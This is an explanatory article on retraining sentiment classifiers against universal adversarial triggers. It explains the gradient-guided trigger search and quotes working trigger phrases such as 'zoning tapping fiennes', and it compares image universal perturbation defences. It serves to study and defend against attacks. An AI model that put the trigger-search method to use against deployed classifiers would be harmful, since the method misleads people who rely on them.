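# Retraining Sentiment Classifiers on Universal Trigger Phrases: How Much Accuracy It Restores

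## What a universal trigger does to a sentiment classifier

A simple sentiment classifier labels a text positive or negative, according to whether it expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Businesses use sentiment classifiers on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts. Researchers often develop and test them on film reviews, which are plentiful and full of opinion.

A universal trigger is a short fixed phrase that, when placed in front of almost any review, can make a sentiment classifier return the wrong label. It can work even when it is gibberish that no human reader would take for an opinion. One natural remedy is adversarial training, which means adding the phrase to some of the training texts, keeping their correct labels, and training the classifier again. Whether this restores the lost accuracy depends a good deal on which phrases the classifier is given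 afterwards.

### The reviews and the classifiers

Much of the work on triggers uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, built it from 11,855 sentences in Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Trigger experiments usually use a version that drops the neutral sentences and keeps two labels. That version is small by current standards, with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development (the set on which researchers tune their methods) and 1,821 for the final test.

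Most of the early experiments tested attacks on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network first replaces each word with a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. It then processes the embeddings in order, updating a running summary of the text after each word. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates, small learned filters that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. The gates help information from early words survive until the end of the text, where a last layer turns the summary into a probability for each label. Because the network processes words in order, any words placed in front of a review enter the summary first.

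Many newer classifiers use transformers instead. A transformer relates all the words of a text to one another at once, without keeping a running summary. BERT appears most often in this literature. It is a transformer that Google trained on large amounts of general text and that others adapt to their own tasks.

### How the search works

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the standard account of triggers, defines a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) that makes a model produce a specific prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. A trigger is meant to work on every input, but in practice it works on many and fails on some. The attacker computes it once, whereas other attacks require a new change for every text. Anyone can then copy the trigger from a web page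 and paste it in front of a review without knowing how the classifier works.

Finding the phrase is an optimisation problem. Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger $t$ that solves

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\,L(\tilde{y},\, f(t;x))\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a review from the dataset $D$, $t;x$ is the review with the trigger in front, $f$ is the classifier, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Take a glowing review and a target label of "negative". If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0; if a trigger pushes that probability up to 95%, the loss falls to about 0.05. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over reviews, and the average is what makes the trigger universal, since a phrase that ruins a handful of reviews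 and leaves the others alone gets a poor score.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing each one would mean running the model on many reviews. Trying them all is impractical, so the search uses the model's gradients to choose which words to try. For an attack on positive reviews, the search works roughly as follows.

The attacker puts "the the the" in front of every review in a batch of positive ones, runs the classifier, and computes the loss for the label "negative". The gradient of that loss shows how the loss would change if the numbers in each trigger word's embedding moved slightly. For a trigger word with embedding $e$ and a possible replacement with embedding $e'$, the product

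$$(e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e} L$$

estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, and the attacker can compute it for the whole vocabulary in one cheap step. The estimate is rough. It assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, and swapping one word for another is a jump. So the search takes only the 20 most promising words from this ranking, tries each of them on the batch for real, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It moves through the three positions from left to right, takes a new batch, and repeats until the phrase settles.

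Searching for a trigger requires access to the model's parameters. In the usual terms, given in *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send it texts and see its outputs, or work from another model. The search is therefore a white-box attack, but using the resulting trigger on a different classifier is a black-box attack.

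### What the phrases did to accuracy

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on the SST development set and measured their effect on the test set. Their main target was a bidirectional LSTM that labels 86.4% of the sentences correctly. They excluded a list of sentiment words from the search so that it could not return obvious triggers such as "awful". For positive reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

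These scores are well below the 50% that random guessing would give because the trigger moved the classifier to the label the attacker had picked. If the extra words had merely confused the classifier, its accuracy should have been near 50%. Longer triggers also did more damage. In the attack on positive reviews, one word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

A second classifier used ELMo embeddings, which are computed from each word's spelling and the words around it. The search for a trigger worked on characters and was limited to a single four-character "word". The string "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" cut it on negative ones from 90.1% to 52.2%. Both strings lowered accuracy less than the three words did, but they are also much shorter.

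In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues report that they also started the search from several random phrases instead of "the the the". Every search ended with a similar loss, and they concluded that multiple effective triggers exist. One run happened to reach "zoning tapping fiennes", and retraining a classifier to ignore that phrase does not by itself protect it from the others.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the search on SST in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They found a trigger that did contain sentiment words, "sucks lifeless lifeless", and it cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%.

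### Triggers that read more like English

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that its words occur an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A crude filter on rare words would catch the phrase, which might make retraining seem unnecessary. Song and colleagues set out to find natural triggers that such a filter would miss.

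Song and colleagues searched over the input of a text generator rather than over words directly. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase, and because it was trained on ordinary English, the phrases tend to look like English. For 1,000 steps, the attack nudges the numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping them close to their starting values because distant values produce garbage. They ran this from 256 starting points, then ranked the resulting phrases by a score that combined the damage to the classifier with the phrase's probability under GPT-2, a general language model.

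They tested the phrases on a two-layer LSTM. For comparison, they ran the Wallace search on the same classifier, again without sentiment words. The table gives the share of SST test reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Words in trigger | Positive reviews, natural trigger | Positive reviews, Wallace search | Negative reviews, natural trigger | Negative reviews, Wallace search |
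|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The natural triggers are weaker in every row, but some are still strong. "Combined energy efficiency" left the classifier right on only a fifth of negative reviews, and "but neither the" more than halved its accuracy on positive ones. Not all of them are fluent, and the eight-word trigger against negative reviews reads "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". They are harder to notice than the Wallace triggers, though a careful reader would still notice many of them. In side-by-side comparisons, human raters found the new triggers more natural 78% of the time. When raters judged single texts, they accepted 44% of reviews with the new triggers as natural, compared with 23% of those with the Wallace triggers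 and 83% of untouched reviews.

Song and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack that used no gradients. They drew 256 random three-word strings and kept whichever hurt the classifier most. The best string reduced accuracy to 49% on positive reviews and 33% on negative reviews, so harmful phrases are evidently not rare. It is less clear how much they differ from one another. Against positive reviews, the Wallace search returned "drown soggy timeout" at three words, "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout" at five, and a string containing "soggy timeout" at eight. Some effective triggers are very similar, and a classifier that learned to resist one might also gain a little protection against others like it.

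Triggers also lower the accuracy of classifiers they were not fitted to. Song and colleagues took phrases they had found on the LSTM and put them in front of reviews for a BERT classifier. On clean text, BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on positive reviews and 91.2% on negative ones. The triggers lowered it by 13.9 points on positive reviews and 51.2 points on negative ones. When phrases found on BERT were used against the LSTM, accuracy fell by 41.3 points on positive reviews and 25.3 points on negative ones. The experiment does not show why the drops vary so much by direction and label.

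An attacker does not need the training data to find triggers. *MINIMAL* (2021) generates artificial example texts from the classifier itself and runs the trigger search on those. On SST, its triggers cut accuracy by more than 70% for both labels, and triggers found on an LSTM with ordinary word embeddings cut accuracy by more than 50% on an LSTM with ELMo embeddings. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that universal phrases attached at the end of documents also work on a newer kind of decision model that receives its question as part of the input, and that they transfer across datasets and tasks.

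### Counting the damage

Three numbers describe how a classifier performs under attack, and papers do not always report the same one. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified texts the classifier labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it labels correctly after the attack changes them. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct labels that become wrong after the attack.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of a software library for such attacks, works through a case with an LSTM and 200 film reviews. The attack in it misspells words and adds no trigger, but the arithmetic is the same:

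- The classifier labels 157 of the 200 reviews correctly, so clean accuracy is 157/200, or 78.5%.
- The attack flips 128 of those 157, so the attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%.
- The remaining 29 survive, so attacked accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%.

The 43 reviews that the classifier got wrong from the start are left out because, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a mistake on such a text could reflect a lack of ability as easily as a lack of robustness. A success rate can often be estimated from accuracy figures. When "zoning tapping fiennes" took accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, it must have flipped at least 66% of the reviews that the classifier had right (57.1 / 86.2). The true rate may be higher, because the trigger is also added to reviews that the classifier already had wrong and may turn a few of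 them right by accident.

Accuracy on attacked reviews can mislead when used alone to judge a repair. Trigger experiments usually test only positive or only negative reviews at a time, and a classifier that labelled every review positive would score 100% on the positive ones under any attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues therefore require that a retrained model keep an acceptable accuracy on the original reviews as well as improve on the attacked ones. Scores also depend on the classifier. The same three-word trigger search left accuracy at 29% on the LSTM of Wallace and colleagues and 19% on that of Song and colleagues, so a ten-point difference between two papers may come from the models rather than from any defence.

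### Phrases from the training data and new ones

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier on reviews that begin with "zoning tapping fiennes" and then tests it on other reviews that begin with the same phrase. This is a test on a seen trigger, one that was in the retraining data. A high score means that the classifier has learned to ignore that phrase, which is useful if people are already pasting it into reviews.

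An attacker who can study the retrained classifier has no reason to use the old phrase. He can start again from "the the the" and follow the new model's gradients to a fresh trigger. Only a test on fresh triggers shows whether retraining has made the classifier harder to attack or just vulnerable to different phrases. Since the search finds many effective phrases on an ordinary classifier, a good score on a trigger seen in retraining is poor evidence about fresh ones.

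A classifier can be much more accurate on old attacks than on new ones even when nobody has repaired it. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, using attacks that swap words for synonyms separately for each text. They trained a BERT classifier on the two-label version of SST and saved the texts from an attack that cut its accuracy to 19.2%. They then trained two more BERT classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The new classifiers scored 45.0% and 45.6% on the saved texts, but 18.7% and 20.3% when Si and colleagues ran the attack again on each one.

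A defence that did nothing would therefore have appeared to restore about 26 points of accuracy. The saved texts relied on quirks of one model, so a new model with different quirks classified many of them correctly. The apparent gain was even larger with a stronger word-swapping attack. Accuracy was 5.7% for the original classifier, while the new ones scored about 45% on the saved texts and about 3% on new attacks.

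The effect is probably smaller for universal triggers. A trigger has to work on hundreds of reviews at once, so it can rely less on quirks, and the transfers between LSTM and BERT show that triggers can keep much of their effectiveness on a quite different model. Researchers can also choose the saved attacks more carefully. Sourati and colleagues kept only altered texts that had fooled three separate models, so that the collection would depend less on any one of them. Even so, a retrained classifier always differs somewhat from the model that produced the old triggers, and that difference alone may account for part of any gain on them.

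A test on fresh triggers measures the classifier against only one search, with a set budget of words, candidates and restarts. If that search finds no harmful trigger, an attacker may still succeed with a longer phrase or a longer search.

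## Training against one shared perturbation: the objective and the first tests on images

Researchers first tried adversarial training against universal attacks on image classifiers. Most of them then ran a new attack on the retrained model, which is also the test that matters for triggers. The image counterpart of a trigger is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes a classifier mislabel most pictures it is added to. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and many of the experiments allow a change of at most 8 or 10 in any pixel, which people can hardly see.

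### The objective

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, write the task as a min-max problem, in which the developer and the attacker pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w,\,x_i+\delta)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ training images, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ for the cap on its size. The attacker wants to raise $l$, the loss for the correct label. (The trigger search used the loss for the wrong label, which the attacker wants to lower.) In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the one $\delta$ that raises the average loss the most for given weights. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights under which even that $\delta$ does little harm.

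Ordinary adversarial training has a very similar formula, with the maximum inside the sum:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} l(w,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

Every image now gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, which makes the attacker stronger. In an invented example with two images and two permitted perturbations, the first perturbation gives a loss of 3 on image A and 1 on image B, and the second gives 1 on A and 3 on B. An attacker who can choose separately for each image reaches an average loss of 3, while one who must use the same perturbation on both reaches only 2.

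Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that the average loss on clean images is never higher than the loss under the worst universal perturbation, which is never higher than the loss under the worst separate perturbations. This is because a universal attacker can choose to add nothing, and an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can use the same one every time. So a model that withstands separate perturbations of a given size also withstands universal ones of that size. But training a model to withstand separate perturbations usually lowers its accuracy on clean images, because it must also resist many attacks that a universal attacker cannot carry out.

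The loss on a single image has no upper limit, so a perturbation could raise the plain average loss a lot by making the model very confident in one wrong answer, even if the model still labels the other images correctly. Both groups therefore cap the loss for each image. Mummadi and colleagues set the cap so that the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

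### Two ways to run the training

Taken literally, the formula requires a full search for the worst perturbation after every change to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues change the weights 80,000 times in one training run, so a full search each time would take far too long. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this.

One approach is to alternate full attacks with long spells of retraining. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) does this by adapting fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. Each round trains the network for several thousand steps, runs a full attack on it, and adds the new perturbation to a collection. The next round trains on the original images and on copies with every perturbation in the collection, because a network trained only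 on the latest perturbation might become vulnerable to an earlier one again.

The other approach is to update the perturbation and the model together. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation throughout training. For each batch of 128 images, they move the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss, then move the perturbation one step in the direction that raises it. The perturbation is never fully optimized, but it improves along with the model. This doubles the training time, because each batch needs two gradient computations. A faster version gets both gradients from a single computation and adds almost no training time.

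Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can stay effective as the weights change. Their method computes new perturbations for every batch, each shared by a group of images. With groups of 64, a batch of 128 images gets two perturbations. A perturbation that must work on 64 images is close to a universal one, and computing these shared perturbations takes no longer than computing a separate one for each image in the batch.

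### Retraining on ten fixed perturbations

The earliest of these tests is also the closest to what a developer with a list of known triggers would do. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested a network called VGG-F on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes when the perturbation is added. It resembles the attack success rate but also counts images the network already misclassified. Before any retraining, a universal perturbation fooled VGG-F on 93.7% of the validation images.

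The researchers computed ten different perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the training data. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten. They added each perturbation only as strongly as needed to fool the network on that image, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting. They then searched for a new perturbation against the retrained network, and it fooled the network on 76.2% of the images.

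The retraining had helped, but an attacker who computed a new perturbation against the retrained network could still change three labels in four. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then repeated the procedure with ten perturbations computed against that network, and the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further repetitions did not bring it below 76.2%. Error on clean images rose slightly.

They give no fooling rate for the ten old perturbations on the retrained network, so the experiment does not show how differently it performed on old and new ones. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, find the small gain unsurprising, since a model trained on fixed perturbations should resist only those. The original paper also reports five perturbations computed for another network by shuffling the images. Any two had a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 (identical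 patterns would give 1), which means they were nearly unrelated as directions in pixel space. Ten examples may therefore cover very little of the range of possible perturbations.

More recent work does compare old and new perturbations on the same repaired networks. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) fine-tune a network on images altered individually so that a few features dominate its internal activity, as universal perturbations also tend to do. They never train on a universal perturbation. Across six networks, accuracy under attack averaged 12.1% before the repair. Afterwards it averaged 66.5% against the perturbations computed for the original networks, but 48.6% against new ones computed by running the same attack on the repaired networks.

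Testing only on the old perturbations would therefore have overstated attacked accuracy by about 18 points, even though the networks had not trained on them. This gap is smaller than the one Si and colleagues found with synonym swaps, but it is a third of the apparent gain. Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on ten precomputed perturbations. Clean accuracy held steady and attacked accuracy reached 47.6%, but they had given the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing in advance which wrong label the attacker was aiming for.

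### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

Results improve a great deal when the attack changes during training. Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, on which they trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network. After training each network, they searched for a new universal perturbation against it, so the attacked columns below show accuracy under new attacks.

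| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2% | 9.2% | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | not tested | not tested |
| One shared perturbation, two steps per batch | 93.5% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| One shared perturbation, one joint step | 93.5% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training against the shared perturbation restored nearly all the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. Training with separate perturbations also worked, as the ordering of the losses implies, but it lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Results were weaker on ImageNet, the harder task, where the two-step version recovered 38 of the 52.5 points lost to the attack and lowered clean accuracy by seven points. The version that needs less compute recovered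 less than half of the lost points.

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented the method, because Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, and got similar figures. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-18, rose from 20.9% to 88.5% under attack and fell from 94.9% to 93.7% on clean images. They also noticed that a universal perturbation hurts some classes more than others. On an undefended network, one perturbation lowered accuracy on every class except birds. So they trained with ten perturbations, one per class, each updated only on images of its own class. Accuracy under attack rose further, to 93.0%, and clean accuracy barely changed, at 93.6%.

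These high scores are against perturbations of the size used in training. Mummadi and colleagues measured how large a universal perturbation has to be before the network gets 75% of the images wrong. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the size was 14.9 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 without loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 if the developer accepted a fall in clean accuracy from 93.3% to about 90%. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, it rose from 8.4 to 25.6, with a loss of about five points in clean accuracy. An attacker can still break these networks, but only with a pattern that anyone would see. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller pattern that does the same damage.

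Mummadi and colleagues also re-tested the two methods that rely on full attacks. The pool of ten perturbations and the growing collection of Pérolat and colleagues both gave a worse trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training with separate perturbations. They also took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch, compared with 189 for the shared method. The accuracy and robustness results conflict with an earlier finding on CIFAR-10 that the growing collection gave protection and ordinary adversarial training gave none. Pérolat and colleagues attributed their result to the large perturbations they tested, of up to 16. The re-test deserves more weight because it covered training perturbations from 2 to 26 and several balances between clean and attacked images, though it did not copy the original setup exactly.

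Training on a shared perturbation does not fully protect a network against attacks that fit a new perturbation to each image. When Shafahi and colleagues ran such an attack on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained this way, its accuracy fell to 17.2%.

### What changes with words

For a trigger of $k$ words from a vocabulary $V$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{t\in V^{k}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w,\,[t;x_i])$$

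where $[t;x_i]$ is the review with the trigger in front. The formula looks much the same, but the inner problem is different in ways that affect both the training and what one can expect from it.

Shafahi and colleagues can adjust every pixel of their perturbation slightly after each batch, but words are discrete, so an attacker can change a trigger only by swapping a whole word. Wallace and colleagues tried moving the embeddings in small steps, as in an image attack, and found that this converged more slowly than ranking replacement words. Because whole-word swaps make it awkward to update the trigger and model together, it is more natural to alternate between them, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did when they retrained a classifier on SST.

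The cap $\varepsilon$ has no close equivalent for triggers either. It keeps an image perturbation faint, whereas a trigger is limited only by its length and the words the attacker allows, and a single word can strongly affect the prediction. However, a trigger leaves the review intact, so a text classifier could in principle label it correctly by ignoring the three words added before it. An image perturbation alters every pixel, so the network never receives the clean image.

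The image attack most similar to a trigger phrase is the adversarial patch, a disc that covers part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Pérolat and colleagues also tested their method on patches. They placed the patch at random positions, with a diameter of 40% of the image on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 50% on ImageNet. On both datasets, the network trained on past patches was clearly more accurate than an ordinary network when tested on a new patch. The text classifier's task is easier in one respect, because a trigger phrase doesn't hide any of the original text.

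The per-class idea of Benz and colleagues is also hard to avoid with sentiment, because a phrase that pushes reviews towards "negative" raises the loss on positive reviews but lowers it on negative ones. When the loss is averaged over both, even a very damaging trigger can look harmless. A developer therefore needs at least two triggers in training, one for each label, and should expect attackers to do the same. Benz and colleagues remark that per-class perturbations are not a practical attack on photographs, because the attacker does not know the class of the next image. They are practical for reviews, since someone who adds a trigger to a review can read it first and choose the trigger to suit.

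### A toy classifier

An invented example shows why retraining can work perfectly on old triggers but only partly on new ones. Suppose a classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights, and calls the text positive if the total is above zero. One positive review scores +3.0. The attacker adds the three most negative words that the rules allow, which have weights of -2.0, -1.8 and -1.5. They lower the total by 5.3 to -2.3, so the label flips to negative.

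The developer now retrains the classifier on many reviews with this trigger in front, half of them positive and half negative. The trigger's three words no longer predict sentiment. Suppose training sets their weights to exactly zero. The review then scores +3.0 with or without the trigger, so the classifier has recovered fully on the trigger it was retrained on.

The attacker searches again. The best three words left have weights of -1.4, -1.3 and -1.2, which together lower the score by 3.9. The review drops to -0.9 and flips again. Another review starts at +5.0. The first trigger had flipped it by lowering it to -0.3, but the new one lowers it only to +1.1, so it stays positive.

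| Score of the review | Original classifier, first trigger | Retrained, first trigger | Retrained, fresh trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | -2.3 (wrong) | +3.0 (right) | -0.9 (wrong) |
| +5.0 | -0.3 (wrong) | +5.0 (right) | +1.1 (right) |

More generally, retraining protects positive reviews that score between 3.9 and 5.3. Reviews above 5.3 were never at risk, and positive reviews below 3.9 are as vulnerable to a fresh trigger as they were to the first one. The accuracy restored on fresh triggers therefore depends on how much weaker the next-best words are and how many reviews score between 3.9 and 5.3. If the vocabulary has many words almost as strong as the first three, retraining restores very little. Accuracy on the seen trigger is perfect either way, so it doesn't show how much retraining helps against fresh ones.

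Even here, retraining causes some errors on reviews that nobody has attacked. Suppose a negative review contains the word that used to weigh -2.0, and its other words add up to +0.5. The original classifier scored it -1.5 and correctly classified it as negative. The retrained one scores it +0.5 and classifies it as positive.

A real network can do worse or better than the toy classifier. In the toy, every further round of retraining helps because fewer strong words remain. If the next three have weights of -1.1, -1.0 and -0.8, even the +3.0 review is still classified as positive, with a score of +0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got no such benefit from a second round, possibly because changing a deep network's weights to remove one weakness can create another. But the toy only adds up weights, so it can't take word position into account. An LSTM or a transformer can, and it could learn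 to discount whatever comes before the first real sentence. That would protect it from new triggers at the start of a review, though not necessarily from the same words at the end.

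## Retraining on generated triggers: the 2026 experiment on film reviews

Arockiaraj and colleagues attacked and retrained a real sentiment classifier in the same way as the toy one, and repeated the cycle 100 times on SST. This appears to be the only published experiment that retrains a sentiment classifier on universal triggers, so it deserves a close reading even though the paper is short.

The paper came out in May 2026, but its newest reference is from 2021, and its classifier seems to date from that earlier period too. Arockiaraj and colleagues do not name the network, but it was probably an LSTM. They built on the code of Wallace and colleagues, whose own sentiment classifiers were LSTMs. The reviews printed in the 2026 paper also contain a placeholder for unknown words. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words needs such a placeholder, while BERT can usually split a rare word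 into pieces.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the ordinary SST reviews.
2. Search for triggers against the classifier in its current state, with the gradient method of Wallace and colleagues.
3. Take a share of the training reviews, called β, and put a trigger from the generated set in front of each. A β of 0.6 means 60% of the reviews.
4. Retrain the classifier for up to *n* epochs (passes through the training data).
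5. Return to step 2.

Another setting, α, determines whether the original reviews stay in the training data. When α is 1, the classifier retrains on the originals and the copies with triggers, and when α is 0, it retrains only on the copies. If α is 0 and β is 1.0, every text it trains on after the first stage begins with a trigger.

The main runs used *n* = 5, and 100 rounds took about two hours. All the triggers were meant to make negative reviews look positive to the classifier.

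The description does not make clear whether the set of triggers in step 3 keeps those from all earlier rounds, like the growing collection that Pérolat and colleagues used for images. Arockiaraj and colleagues write of "adding in more adversarial triggers" as training goes on, which suggests that it does. It is also unclear whether triggers go in front of both positive and negative reviews. They probably do, because Arockiaraj and colleagues define β as a percentage of the whole dataset.

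### How much accuracy came back

The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the rise in accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy the attack originally took away.

| Training data after the first stage | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% | |
| Originals, plus copies of 60% with triggers | 78.7% | 32.9% | 38% |
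| Originals, plus copies of all with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% | 38% |
| Only copies with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% | 58% |

Before retraining, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 79.4 points. The best retraining run restored 45.8 of those points, apparently without reducing accuracy on clean reviews, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews. The attack success rate, the share of correct labels that the trigger flipped, was at least 96% before retraining and at least 42% after it.

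This is better than the result Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got with ten fixed image perturbations, but it falls short of the 72% that Shafahi and colleagues regained on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the attacks and tasks differ so much.

In the abstract, Arockiaraj and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy from 0.12 to 0.48, but their results table starts from 0.03. Arockiaraj repeats the abstract's claim in *Sensible Universal Adversarial Triggers*, an undated project page. The 0.12 probably comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which they looked for triggers that read more like English. They kept only words that fitted common grammatical patterns and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The resulting triggers cut accuracy on negative reviews to 12.1%. For the retraining experiment, they describe the plain Wallace search, which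 is a somewhat stronger attack.

The two experiments also seem to use different classifiers, since accuracy on clean negative reviews was 89.3% in the attack experiment and only 82.5% in the retraining experiment. Comparing the 0.12 with the 0.48 therefore mixes two attacks and two models, and it understates the gain as 36 points instead of 46.

### Only the negative reviews count

The attack is meant to flip the label of negative reviews, and Arockiaraj and colleagues score it only on those reviews. Their clean accuracy figures also cover only negative reviews. Each figure corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 428, the number of negative reviews in the two-label development set. The original classifier got 353 of them right without a trigger and 13 with one. The best retrained classifier got 359 right without a trigger and 209 with one.

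Retraining caused no apparent loss of accuracy on negative reviews, but the reported results don't include positive ones. A classifier that had only become more likely to answer "negative" would also improve in both columns.

The toy classifier shows how that could happen. Suppose the triggers add 5 points to every score, and every training review now begins with one. The easiest repair is to subtract 5 from every total. A negative review that originally scored -1.0 then scores -1.0 with a trigger and -6.0 without one, so it is classified correctly either way. A test on negative reviews alone would therefore show no problem. But a positive review that originally scored +3.0 now scores -2.0 without a trigger, so it is misclassified.

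The original classifier mislabelled 75 of the clean negative reviews. A shift towards negative predictions large enough to cancel the triggers should have corrected nearly all of these errors, but the best retrained classifier still mislabelled 69 reviews. In the two runs that kept the original reviews, the number of errors rose to 91 and 94. These results rule out a shift that large, though a smaller one remains possible. Scoring the 444 positive reviews in the same development set would have settled whether one occurred.

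### Whether the triggers were fresh

Arockiaraj and colleagues do not state outright whether the attacked scores come from fresh triggers, which affects how useful the results are. Their description suggests that they do, since they search for new triggers at the end of every round and plot attacked accuracy round by round. But the attacked reviews could also be a fixed set, made once with a trigger for the original classifier. In that case, the scores would probably measure accuracy on a trigger already used in retraining.

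The slow progress makes it unlikely that the classifier kept meeting the same three words, because classifiers usually learn to resist a fixed attack quickly. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes many rounds of attack and retraining on images. In each round, the retrained model classified nearly all the attacked images correctly, but a new attack trained against that model worked again. A film-review classifier retrained on one fixed phrase should likewise have returned to about 80% accuracy within a few rounds. After 20 rounds, however, the classifier's accuracy on reviews that began with a trigger phrase was between 11% and 23%, depending on the settings.

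The scores under attack were therefore almost certainly measured on triggers the classifier had not seen in retraining, which makes the 58% more meaningful than a much higher score on seen triggers would be.

However, the score also depends on how good the search is. Retraining can make a classifier's gradients a poorer guide to harmful words without making those words harmless. Arockiaraj and colleagues could have checked for this with their random-phrase search, which was like the one Song and colleagues tried. In their attack experiments, it cut the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews to 20.3%, while the gradient search cut it to 9.3%. They do not report trying random phrases on the retrained classifier. If random phrases had pushed its accuracy well below 48.8%, part of the gain would have come from a weakened gradient search.

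### Twenty rounds and a hundred

Before the long runs, Arockiaraj and colleagues tried several settings for 20 rounds each.

| Epochs per round | β | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 83.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 81.5% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 82.0% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 82.9% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 84.1% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 78.7% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 82.9% | 23.1% |

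They conclude that a higher β seems to help and that the number of epochs makes no significant difference. Neither conclusion fits the table well. With five epochs per round, the two lower values of β gave higher attacked accuracy than the two higher ones. At a β of 0.6, increasing the number of epochs from one to five doubled attacked accuracy.

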